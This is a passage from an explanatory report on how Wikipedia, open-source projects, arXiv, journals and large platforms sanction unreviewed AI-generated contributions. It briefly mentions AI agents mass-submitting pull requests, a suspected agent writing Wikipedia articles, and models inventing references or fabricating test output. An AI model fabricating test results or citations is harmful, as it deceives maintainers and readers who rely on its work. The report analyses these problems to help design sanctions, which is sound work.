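Speed was another concern. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, told Adair that an AI agent can run all day and cause much more disruption than a human editor, even one who uses a language model. A suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles earlier that month.

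An opponent objected that the ban rewards lying about AI use. The information page asks editors to disclose any use of a model to generate or modify text in the edit summary, a short note attached to each change. An editor who drafts a paragraph with a model, checks every source and discloses the model's use has admitted to breaking the rule. If they don't disclose it, they leave only stylistic signs, which are not enough for a sanction.

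This objection is strongest for careful editors. Before March, they could disclose their AI use and defend it by showing that they had reviewed the text, but that defence now works only if one of the exceptions applies. Careless editors already had reasons to hide their AI use, because disclosure would have invited others to check their text. The ban may therefore discourage some honest disclosures from the editors whose AI text is least likely to be bad. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit of keeping out unreviewed text depends on how many such editors there are.

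Other editors wanted a stricter rule. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the ban but did not think it went far enough.

### The seven features on Wikipedia

| Feature | Wikipedia's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Adding AI-generated or AI-rewritten text to articles outside the exceptions. Repeatedly posting AI-written comments in discussions can also lead to a block. |
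| Standard of proof | Unambiguous signs of AI for speedy deletion, more than style for a sanction, and a match in timing and pattern for presumptive removal. |
| Steps | Usually warnings, then temporary or partial blocks, then an indefinite block or a ban. Administrators can skip steps. |
| Expiry | No fixed date. Past blocks stay on record, but administrators should not normally block someone over a problem that has clearly ended. |
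| Recipient | The account, and often the internet addresses it used. A bot's edits count as those of the editor responsible for it. |
| Way back | A commitment to change, sometimes with conditions. |
| Appeal | An administrator who was not involved reviews the block. There is no set limit on the number of requests. |

Administrators are likely to reject an appeal that looks AI-written without considering it further, so people who appeal are better off writing the request themselves. This puts anyone who depends on a model to write English at a disadvantage, even if the block was a mistake.

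An appeal also doesn't help an editor who is wrongly accused but never sanctioned, because there is no block for an administrator to lift. In a forum thread titled *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly their own work. They complained to the Arbitration Committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, and both turned them down. This is one person's account of an unresolved dispute, but it points to a gap in the rules when the only harm is a public accusation.

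## How do open-source projects sanction unreviewed AI code?

Most open-source projects that have an AI policy let contributors use AI, and they respond to unreviewed AI code mainly by closing the pull request. Some also ban the contributor. Few describe escalating penalties like Wikipedia's, where administrators usually move from warnings to temporary blocks to indefinite ones.

### What the policies threaten

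Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub for rules on contributors' use of AI. They looked in dedicated policy files, contribution guidelines and instruction files for coding agents. After discarding false matches by hand, they had policies from 245 repositories, or about one in eight. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, to reach 281. These rules are very new. A wider search of 10,000 repositories found 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 of them from 2026.

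Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, usually with conditions, and 14.9% forbid it. A high level of human involvement, such as understanding, reviewing and testing the code, is required by 67.3% of the policies. Most projects therefore object to unreviewed AI code rather than all AI code, which was roughly Wikipedia's position in August 2025. Projects are stricter about conversation, and 27.8% of the policies forbid AI-written comments and replies, twice as many as permit them.

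The researchers also recorded 188 countermeasures against AI slop.

| Countermeasure | Count | Share of the 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing pull requests with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Banning or blocking users | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallowing autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restricting new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
| Requiring approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Adding instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
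| Labelling the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limiting the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Accepting no pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Denouncing users publicly | 3 | 1.6% |

These are shares of the countermeasures, not of the policies. If each policy counts at most once per row, about a third of the 281 policies threaten closure, one in seven threatens a ban, and at least 93 contain no countermeasure. The counts are also less certain than the figures on permission, because the researchers' agreement test did not cover countermeasures. In that test, two of the researchers independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed 90% of the time.

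None of the ten countermeasures is a warning or a fixed-term suspension. Some policies still have two steps, because they reserve bans for repeat offenders. Yang and colleagues report that the maintainers of pandas, a data-analysis library, may ban users who repeatedly break its guidelines. The *AI Policy* of ESLint, a JavaScript tool, lets maintainers close undisclosed AI work without review and block people who repeatedly violate the policy. Neither wording specifies how many violations count as repeated, or over what period.

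In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) checked the policies of 209 projects for a list of penalties that included warnings. They print six projects as examples, taken from the start of an alphabetical list. Four of these reject pull requests, one of the four also bans people, and the other two state no penalty. None of the six uses warnings, but this sample is weak evidence about the rest.

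Sanctions are one of the 12 strategies that Yang and colleagues identified in the 67 projects they studied. Many of the others apply before a maintainer reviews anything. Projects require contributors to disclose AI use, show that the code works, or get an issue accepted before they write a patch. A project can also remove the reward for bad submissions, as curl did when it stopped paying for vulnerability reports.

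Requiring evidence can make violations easier to prove. Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires contributors to paste the output of their local tests into every pull request that changes how the software works. A maintainer can see at once if this output is missing, but cannot tell whether someone read the code. Half of the 40 projects that accept AI under AI-specific conditions have a rule of this kind, compared with 4 of the 13 that mainly apply the same quality rules to all code. A model can generate false test output, so the rule works best if the project reruns the tests itself.

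### Drupal: education before bans

The Drupal project, which makes software for building websites, has a policy that comes close to escalating sanctions. The penalties apply to people who repeatedly submit unexplained, untested or disruptive AI code. Moderators try to educate them first. They may also ban someone temporarily, send guidance, and restore the account once they are sure the person has read and understood it. Contributors who show good intent and respond constructively may avoid the temporary ban. Moderators can permanently ban people who clearly disregard the policy or disrespect others.

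The temporary ban ends when the person has understood the guidance, not on a set date. This suits contributors who wrongly believe they have checked their work, because they need to learn what a proper check involves. But somebody has to provide the guidance and judge whether the person understood it, and Drupal acknowledges that its staff and moderators have limited capacity. The policy is stricter with anyone who posts code in an issue and ignores the feedback, and they are likely to lose their account.

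Drupal relies on account bans partly because its contributors work together on the same issues and merge requests (Drupal's equivalent of pull requests). In the debate over the policy, one maintainer explained that unreviewed AI output often arrives in an issue that somebody else opened or a merge request already in progress, so closing the issue or request would also reject other people's genuine work. Maintainers can undo the bad changes and reprimand the person, but if that fails, the maintainer saw very few other options short of a ban.

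The same maintainer listed two sanctions that involve the contributor's employer. Drupal gives credit for contributions, and some employers seem to tell their staff to earn it with worthless work. Maintainers can complain to the employer, or the company can lose its listing in Drupal's marketplace. A company that sells Drupal services has far more to lose than someone who can open a new account, and it can change what it asks of its staff. Drupal used similar measures a few years ago against people who posted pointless screenshots for credit. The behaviour eventually slowed, but only after what the maintainer called a losing battle. AI output is also harder to dismiss than a screenshot.

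### Oxc: a ban for repeated slop

Hora and colleagues quote a much shorter rule from Oxc, a collection of JavaScript tools, under which maintainers immediately close low-quality or unreviewed AI content and ban contributors who repeatedly submit low-quality pull requests. Oxc's *Code of Conduct* has a longer scale for other misconduct, with a permanent ban at the fourth level for behaviour such as sustained harassment.

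A contributor loses very little from the first closure. In the earlier example, an unchecked submission had a 3% chance of getting caught, and an accepted patch was worth one hour to its author. The expected loss from skipping the check is therefore less than two minutes, while a proper check takes two hours. Even if maintainers caught every unchecked patch, the author would lose only one hour per patch. Closure saves reviewers from spending more time on a bad patch, but it gives the author little reason to check the next one. Only the ban could provide that reason, and it affects only people who come back to the same project.

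### Ghostty: a public denouncement list

In August 2025, Ghostty, a terminal program, required contributors only to disclose their use of AI, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. Five months later, its founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, announced an immediate ban for anyone who contributed bad AI-generated content (mitchellh, 2026, *Updated AI usage policy for contributions*). Hashimoto thought the ease of using AI had multiplied bad contributions by ten or more.

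Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* puts people whose contributions are bad and clearly AI-made on a public denouncement list. The list blocks all their future contributions, and other projects may use it to identify them. This is a one-strike rule, and the policy contains no end date or appeal. The policy exempts maintainers because they have already proved their judgement. Junior developers who want to learn can still get help if they don't use AI.

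Graphite, a graphics editor, also has a one-strike rule. Its *AI contribution policy* says maintainers may treat agent-written pull requests as malicious spam and ban the sender. The ban applies only to Graphite, whereas Ghostty's list could lead many projects to block someone after a single bad contribution. Those projects would not need to keep their own records, so sharing the list raises S, the loss from a strike in the deterrence formula, without adding work for their reviewers.

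Hashimoto also wrote Vouch, a tool that lets projects keep lists of people they trust and people they denounce. Only those with write access to a project can add names, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Hashimoto lets each project decide whom to denounce and how, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026). Projects also choose the consequences, so entries on different projects' lists can mean different things.

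Projects have conflicting rules about crediting AI tools. Contributors to RustPython must name their AI tool in commit messages, the notes attached to each change. Contributors to requests, a widely used Python library, must remove any label that credits an AI as co-author. Someone who follows one project's practice in the other could break a rule without being careless about the code.

Outsiders can also combine the lists. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, the developer rosslazer describes a crawler that collects Vouch files from across GitHub and computes a score for each user. A project that relied on such a score could reject someone because of a pull request it had never seen. That person could still return under a new account, unless the project also requires someone to vouch for newcomers.

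### LLVM: what a contribution is worth

LLVM applies its standard reply, label and locked conversation to one submission at a time. These measures follow from its "golden rule" that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. A patch that takes three hours to review and is worth one hour to the project breaks this rule, however carefully its author checked it.

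Under the rule, maintainers do not have to prove that nobody read the code. They judge instead whether the patch is worth the effort it takes to review, though according to the policy nobody can weigh this objectively. Honest work can also fail this test, because a newcomer's first patches may well take more effort to review than they are worth. Before language models, maintainers often reviewed such patches anyway, since sending one was a sign that the person might become a long-term contributor. In the debate over the draft policy, one participant warned against rejecting careful work, such as support for a rarely used type of processor, merely because it takes effort to review.

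LLVM's draft policy was harsher than the final one. It had maintainers tell the contributor that the pull request appeared to be "extractive" and then stop engaging. Under the adopted version, maintainers ask for changes and add the "extractive" label only once the pull request is clearly not making progress. A participant in the debate had described how disengaging could backfire if two experienced maintainers saw the label and left, and the only remaining reviewer, the author's coworker, approved the patch.

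Other projects have borrowed LLVM's approach. For example, webpack's *AI Policy* repeats its explanation of extractive contributions almost word for word.

### Why maintainers close instead of counting

Issuing a formal strike takes more work than closing a pull request, because somebody has to save the evidence, inform the contributor, look up earlier strikes and answer objections. The developer Will McGugan feels bad about closing a pull request without comment, but also resents writing a response that the author will probably ignore. In his experience, most AI slop comes from a fairly small number of people who have sent dozens or hundreds of pull requests to other projects and never follow up on comments.

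Separate records for each project would miss many of these people. In the earlier example, someone who sends 100 unchecked pull requests to one project can expect three strikes. If they instead send one to each of 100 projects, they can still expect three strikes, but each would be a first offence at a different project. A maintainer can look through a GitHub account's public activity across projects, as McGugan does, but a ban from one project does not carry over to the next.

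A project can report an account to GitHub, which could act against it everywhere on its site. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the policies of six organisations and rated the enforcement rules of matplotlib, a plotting library, as the strongest. Those rules prohibit autonomous agents and threaten both a ban and a report to GitHub.

Maintainers also do not have to give reasons. The Open Transit Software Foundation reserves the right to close, without further explanation, any pull request that looks or feels AI-generated. Brethorst (2025) writes that the foundation's maintainers will not debate whether a model produced the work. The maintainers of rqlite, a database, may close AI slop without comment.

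This freedom lets maintainers act on suspicion alone. If they are wrong, the contributor loses one patch, which they may be able to explain and resubmit. That loss is small enough to justify a low standard of proof, but the same foundation also bans people who repeatedly submit AI-generated work, so a few suspicions could lead to a ban. The rule for OBS Studio, a video-recording program, is broader still, because it allows a ban for incorrect submissions made with the help of AI, which could include honest errors.

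AI has also given maintainers less reason to be patient with weak patches, which they used to spend time on partly to train future contributors. The *AI Policy* of Asterisk, a telephony project, describes code review as a way for both sides to learn. If the submitter has barely engaged with the work, reviewers with AI tools could generate the code more efficiently themselves.

But when a project rejects a patch without explanation, contributors who thought it was sound don't learn what was wrong with it. They may conclude that nobody wanted the feature, or that the patch looked too much like AI, and make the next one look more human. Neither conclusion would lead them to test their code. Silence is also hard on beginners who wrote the patch themselves and can't identify the problem.

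Maintainers with good reason not to write an individual explanation because they lack time should still reply, since pasting LLVM's standard reply takes seconds. The maintainers of Vitest, a software-testing tool, use a process that takes almost as little effort. They label pull requests and issues that appear to involve no human, and these close automatically after three days unless a real person responds. This protects contributors whom the maintainers have misjudged, but a response doesn't show that the person has checked the code.

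An explanation would still not help the people McGugan describes, who never read the replies. Nobody knows how many others would learn from an explanation. Hora and colleagues call for research into whether countermeasures reduce low-quality contributions without discouraging legitimate ones.

### The seven features in open-source projects

Many of these projects do not strictly have a strike system, because they close pull requests without recording a violation. However, closed pull requests stay visible on GitHub, so a maintainer who wants to ban a repeat offender can search for earlier ones. The table compares the typical rule with the main departures from it.

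| Feature | Typical rule | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Submitting low-quality AI code, apparently without reviewing it | LLVM also considers whether the work is worth the review time. Some projects penalise undisclosed AI use. |
| Standard of proof | A maintainer's judgement | Ghostty's list is for contributions that are "clearly AI". |
| Steps | Closure, sometimes followed by a ban for repetition | Drupal adds guidance and temporary bans. Ghostty blocks people after one bad contribution. |
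| Expiry | No stated date after which earlier violations stop counting | None among the four projects compared here. |
| Recipient | The account | A Drupal contributor's employer can lose its marketplace listing. |
| Way back | A better pull request after a closure, but no stated route after a ban | Drupal restores a temporarily banned account once the person has understood the guidance. |
| Appeal | No formal procedure | LLVM contributors can justify or improve their work before moderators lock the conversation. |

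## How do preprint servers, conferences and journals punish unchecked AI text?

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, suspends authors for a year if their paper proves that they did not check a model's output. Conferences and journals more often act against the paper, by rejecting, correcting or retracting it. The clearest evidence at all of these venues is a reference to a work that does not exist.

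### How common invented references are

In a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported screening about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, for fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes their method. They looked up the record behind each of the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number (both permanent identifiers), compared it with the citation, filtered out false alarms and checked cases by hand. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

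Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the number of hallucinated citations by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched two large databases for each title, used a language model to discard entries that were not academic works, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. Their data ended in August 2025, and they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 by assuming that the trend continued to December.

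| Archive | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Rise since 2020 in papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in papers with half or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| SSRN (social science preprints) | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
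| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

Nearly two-thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, which consists largely of articles that had passed peer review.

The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At about 50 references per paper, that is roughly 0.01% of references, about 25 times lower than the PubMed Central figure from Zhao and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from references without an identifier, which Topaz and colleagues did not check and where fabrication is likely to be more common. The Topaz figure is best read as a count of confirmed cases, and the Zhao figure as an estimate of the total.

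Estimates of this kind can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be resolved. Errors in reading PDF files had produced identifiers and titles that matched nothing. Zhao and colleagues also had to read PDFs for about 39% of their arXiv papers. Subtracting the baseline removes such errors if their rate stayed constant, and the rise also appears in bioRxiv, whose references came in a structured format.

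Researchers who work on AI make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched all the papers from six language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 for suspicious citations and checked those by hand. It found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated citation, almost all from 2025, and reports this as a lower bound.

### arXiv's one-strike rule

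On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty in a thread on X. Dietterich (2026) reasoned that if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence of unchecked model output, nobody can trust anything else in it. His examples of such evidence were invented references, a chatbot's offer to revise its summary, and an instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers. According to CERN Courier, arXiv regards the penalty as enforcement of its existing standards, not a new rule.

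arXiv runs a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file a complaint about papers that are already online. A section chair has to confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal, The Next Web reports. arXiv's general procedure, *Appealing a moderation decision*, tells authors to submit their reasons through a support portal, and staff pass them to appellate moderators. It predates the announcement and deals with papers that arXiv declined or reclassified, so it gives a suspended author little guidance on what to argue.

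The standard of proof is high, and should be, because automatic checkers can flag references to real works. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through one such checker, which flagged seven as particularly suspicious. All seven referred to real works but had defects such as a missing DOI, a wrong first author or the title of another version. A venue that suspended people on the checker's results alone would have punished authors for flaws in a database. Someone has to establish that the cited work doesn't exist and that the entry isn't a garbled reference to a real one.

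Accounts differ on what happens after the one-year suspension. Dietterich wrote that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must then accept authors' submissions before they can post them on arXiv, and gave no end date. Ars Technica (2026) called this requirement permanent, whereas 4gravitons (2026), a blogger with a background in physics, took it to cover the next few papers. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier in July that suspended authors can request reinstatement once the year is over. He said that in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work, and that it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. arXiv's general moderation rules likewise allow it to require a conventional publication record "in some cases".

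Three accepted papers are only limited evidence that an author checks references carefully. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained. The sample omits preprints that journals rejected, so it understates what reviewers catch. Still, an author could pass this probation without learning to check references. The condition does slow down anyone who wants to post many papers, because each one has to wait for a journal or conference to accept it.

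### Is a year too much for one false reference?

In an interview for *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), Smith College economist Jim Miller compared a hallucinated reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit. Miller thinks these references do little damage because they are so obviously wrong. Miller considers it worse to cite a real paper for a claim it does not make, and Tay agrees that this fault is harder to detect. arXiv would rarely have incontrovertible evidence of it.

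David Sanders, a Purdue biologist who works on research integrity, sees invented references as an easy way to screen for bad papers. He argues that authors who don't check their references are unlikely to have checked their data carefully. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has reported suspect papers in education journals, told Grove that a one-year ban should be the minimum penalty.

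The data are mixed on whether invented references mean the rest of a paper is unreliable. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found a hallucination rate of 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were not systematically checking reference lists, so invented references tend to occur alongside other faults. But the growth has been mainly in papers with only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by 0.1 points. The typical offending paper now has a mostly genuine reference list with one or two invented entries. This proves that those entries went unchecked, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the paper than an entirely invented list would be.

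### How many people has arXiv banned?

arXiv does not appear to have published a number. Without one, nobody outside can tell whether it suspends most of the authors it could or only a few.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the rule consistently. Richardson points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that thousands of arXiv papers a year are likely to contain hallucinated references, and that staff must judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, authors have little reason to change. The workload has grown since then. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.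 It also announces a limit on how often anyone may submit.

Selective enforcement might still deter authors who understand the risk, because the penalty is large and checking references is quick. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. If an author takes ten references from a chatbot, and each has an independent 20% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 89%. Looking up all ten takes perhaps half an hour. If a year's ban would be as bad for the author as losing 200 hours of work, checking is worthwhile once about one in 350 papers with invented references leads to an arXiv ban.

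That seems achievable, since the papers that moderators rejected before the rule already contained about a fifth of the estimated hallucinated citations, although a rejection takes much less work than a ban. As in the earlier examples, the calculation doesn't hold for authors who believe the chatbot found real papers, or for people who value access to arXiv at only a few hours of their time, perhaps because another server would take the same manuscript.

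Many of the authors who submit hallucinated references are inexperienced. Zhao and colleagues counted the earlier publications of each paper's last author, who in many fields is the senior one. On arXiv, last authors whose papers had hallucinated references had published 62% less than comparable authors, and about a third had published nothing before. Newcomers are the least likely to have heard of a penalty announced on X, and they may find it much harder than established professors to get three peer-reviewed acceptances.

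Checking references at submission would be easier if authors cited in a standard format. 4gravitons asks why arXiv authors still write citations as free text when databases in some fields already supply standardized ones. If most citations had to link to a record, an invented citation would produce an error message before anyone had to consider a ban. Tay's seven false alarms suggest that authors would need a way to override the error.

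### Why every co-author is answerable

arXiv's rules make each person who signs a paper individually responsible for all of its contents, however the authors produced them. A suspension can therefore reach someone who never opened the chatbot.

One practical reason to hold every author liable is that moderators see only the finished paper and cannot tell who added a reference. If arXiv punished only the guilty author, the group could name whichever member had least to lose, perhaps a student who was leaving research. Joint liability also gives senior authors a reason to ask how a draft was written before they put their names on it.

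Miller objects that errors creep into economics papers because they often have many authors and pass back and forth several times. Expecting every author to check every citation, Miller argues, would waste the time of people who may be worth thousands of dollars an hour. But the rule doesn't require that. A team of five can have one member check the citations, and if that check is competent, it protects the whole group.

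Each author may assume that someone else has checked the references. In the same example, the check takes half an hour, and there is a 1% chance that arXiv detects an invented reference and bans the authors. If nobody has checked, each author faces an expected loss of about 1.8 hours (0.89 × 0.01 × 200), so any of them would have good reason to check. An author who is 80% sure that a colleague has already done so expects to lose only 21 minutes, which is less than the check would take, and skips it. If all five reason this way, nobody checks and all five risk a ban. Making one person responsible for the references would solve this, provided the others can rely on that person.

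In the data from Zhao and colleagues, hallucination rates fall sharply as teams get larger. Larger teams may have more people who notice a strange reference, or they may have more experience or use AI differently. The data end nine months before the penalty was announced, so the penalty cannot have caused the pattern.

Dividing the work among coauthors doesn't resolve the complaint that the penalty is unfair. A statistician who contributed one analysis and relied on a colleague's false assurance that the references were sound has behaved reasonably, but could still lose access for a year. arXiv could reduce this harm by letting authors show that they had relied on a specific assurance. It would then have to judge what coauthors had told each other, and it already declines to settle authorship disputes within a group.

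### Large collaborations and unwilling authors

Some physics papers have thousands of authors, and arXiv would not suspend them all. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction. arXiv would flag that member for close inspection and might also suspend them.

This works because papers from big experiments must go through an internal process before posting. Fifteen authors from six universities usually have no such process, although each may know as little about the reference list as a member of a large experiment does. The exception therefore helps people in well-organised groups more than people who had little to do with the text.

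Joint responsibility also applies only to people who agreed to be authors. In the replies to Dietterich's thread, Alex Kontorovich asked whether they could be banned if a stranger put their name on an AI-generated paper. Under the policy Sigurðsson describes, they could not, and arXiv would generally refer the stranger to the stranger's institution. Sigurðsson mentions several irregular collaboration papers, including some in which unaffiliated people had listed an entire collaboration as authors without notifying it.

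Consent is harder to establish after the fact, because an author who approved a bad paper has reason to deny it, and an innocent one may be unable to prove they never saw the draft. Another reply suggested that co-authors confirm their authorship. Emailing each author a confirmation link before the paper appears would protect people from impostors and leave a record of who agreed. But it would add a step to every submission, and someone who invents an author could also invent an email address for them.

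### What conferences and journals do

Conferences can reject a paper with fabricated references before it goes to reviewers, which is known as desk rejection. In fields with annual conferences, this can delay publication by months. The authors may still remove the false references and submit again at the next deadline.

In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML used the same penalty against reviewers, rejecting papers by people who had agreed to review without a language model and then used one. The penalty was for breaking that agreement, whether or not the reviewer had checked the model's output. Co-authors also lost their submissions because of reviews they had no part in, and they had less control over those reviews than over the reference lists in their own papers.

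ACM, a computing society that publishes journals and the proceedings of many conferences, can ban authors from submitting to any of them for several years. People it sanctions have 30 days to appeal the finding or the penalty to ACM's appeals committee. Appeals must include new material or other substantive information.

Journals usually deal with one paper at a time. The British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers in May 2026 after complaints about suspected AI-generated references. Its journals use a platform from the publisher Wiley that automatically screens submissions for referencing errors and alerts the editors. The editors then reject the paper or ask the author for corrections, depending on how severe the errors are. The association told Grove that such errors do not always mean the author used AI.

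The heaviest penalty most journals can impose after publication is retraction, a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the work. Tay cites a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of the 14 references reportedly did not exist. These cases are far more extreme than the typical paper in the audit by Zhao and colleagues.

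The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, treats retraction as a correction of the literature, not a punishment. It also holds authors responsible for the parts of a manuscript that an AI tool produced. Sanders agrees that retraction is a correction, but would retract a paper for hallucinated references even if the authors made an honest mistake, because readers can no longer trust the paper. Authors still experience retraction as a penalty, and some funders now treat it as one.

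### Why journals rarely share records of offenders

If a journal rejects a paper for invented references, the author can usually submit it to another journal without the second editor learning of the rejection. Journals treat submissions as confidential, and an editor who warned a competitor would be passing on an accusation that nobody had investigated. If the accusation was wrong, the author could lose several publications and might sue. Sanders wants universities to investigate because they have access to documentation that journals lack. University investigations, however, are slow and often secret.

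Retractions are public, so they serve as a shared record, though nobody designed them for that purpose. India's main research funder will soon require applicants to declare and explain any retractions from the past five years, and India's national university ranking will mark down institutions with many retractions. For a researcher, a retraction is then close to a strike that expires after five years, and it can follow them from one journal to the next. But retractions cover only published work, so a careless author whom an editor catches before publication keeps a clean record.

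Sholto David, who investigates errors in published research, warned Grove that watch lists and ranking penalties could discourage universities from retracting their own bad work. Achal Agrawal, who lobbied for the funder's new rule, concedes that it may sometimes be unfair but considers such penalties necessary as long as institutions reward quantity. A penalty based on retractions deters less if it also harms the people who can start a retraction, because they control the evidence that triggers it.

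### The seven features at arXiv

| Feature | arXiv's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Submitting a paper with AI output that the authors did not check. |
| Standard of proof | "Incontrovertible evidence" in the paper itself, such as invented references or leftover chatbot remarks, which a section chair confirms. |
| Steps | A one-year suspension for the first violation. The announcement sets no separate penalty for a second. |
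| Expiry | The suspension lasts a year. Any peer-review requirement typically ends after three accepted papers. |
| Recipient | Every author who agreed to be listed. In a very large collaboration, the member who posted the paper without clearance. |
| Way back | A request for reinstatement, in some cases followed by a period in which a peer-reviewed venue must accept each paper first. |
| Appeal | Authors can appeal against the ban. |

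## What do the strike systems of large platforms show?

YouTube, Facebook and Xbox have used strikes on far more people than any encyclopedia or software project. Most people they penalise once never get a second penalty, but the companies' figures don't show that the penalty was the reason. Studies with a comparison group provide better evidence, and they find that removing a comment makes its author less likely to break the rules again, at least for a while. The violations were mostly threats, insults and off-topic posts, so the results apply only loosely to unverified AI output.

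### YouTube: warnings that expire

Before 2019, YouTube's penalties depended on where the violation occurred. For example, a first strike on a video led to a 90-day freeze on live streaming, and a second strike led to a two-week freeze on uploads. Creators found this confusing, according to YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*. From February 2019, every strike carried the same penalty, and a first violation brought only a warning, which stayed on the channel permanently.

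YouTube later let creators clear the warning by taking a short course on the policy they had broken. YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* explains that creators wanted more help with the rules and that an unintentional strike could cost them income.

Under YouTube's current rules, a first strike stops a channel from uploading for one week. A second strike within 90 days stops it for two weeks, and after a third in the same period, YouTube may remove the channel permanently. Each strike expires after 90 days, and deleting the video doesn't remove the strike. YouTube can also terminate a channel without warning for a single case of severe abuse.

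A creator who breaks the same rule more than 90 days after finishing YouTube's training course gets another warning and can take another course. Someone could therefore break one rule every few months and never get a strike. YouTube reserves the right to refuse training to repeat offenders, which closes most of this loophole.

### Meta: more warnings before a block

Facebook's penalties used to rise quickly to a 30-day block on posting. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, gives several reasons for the change. Long blocks frustrated well-meaning people, some of whom had done nothing wrong, and taught them little about the rules. The blocks also made it harder to spot patterns of violations, so some bad actors stayed on the site longer. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had pressed for more proportionate penalties.

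Meta now gives a warning for the first strike and limits specific features, such as posting in groups, for the second through sixth. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the seventh strike stops a person from posting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven days, and any later strike for 30 days. Meta may disable the account if violations continue. It can impose heavier penalties immediately for severe violations.

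According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, strikes expire after a year, and the company may count several posts as one strike if it removes them together without a separate notice for each. Grouping posts this way is fair to a person who had no chance to correct a mistake. But if a software project copied the rule, an AI agent that opened 50 bad pull requests overnight might get a single strike.

People can also erase a first strike by completing a short exercise, once every 12 months. Between January and April 2025, 7.1 million eligible Facebook users viewed the notice about their violation, and 2.1 million finished the exercise. Nearly half of the users who answered a survey chose "I didn't know the rule", and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. Both answers excuse the person giving them, but the first fits the earlier point that a penalty can't deter someone who has never heard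 of it. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* doesn't report how many people violated the rules again after finishing the exercise.

### Xbox: eight strikes

Players kept asking Xbox how repeated penalties added up and when their account would be back in good standing. In August 2023 it introduced a system in which players can see their record, as Xbox (2023) describes. A violation earns one or more strikes depending on its severity, and each strike lasts six months. TechRaptor reports that profanity and cheating earn one strike each, and sexually inappropriate behaviour two. It also gives the length of suspension for each total:

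| Strikes on record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days suspended | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 60 | 365 |

A suspension covers social features such as messaging and multiplayer games. Suspended players can still play alone and keep what they have bought, unless they commit one of the most serious violations. The strikes that lead to a year-long suspension expire before it ends, so a player who serves it in full returns with a clean record.

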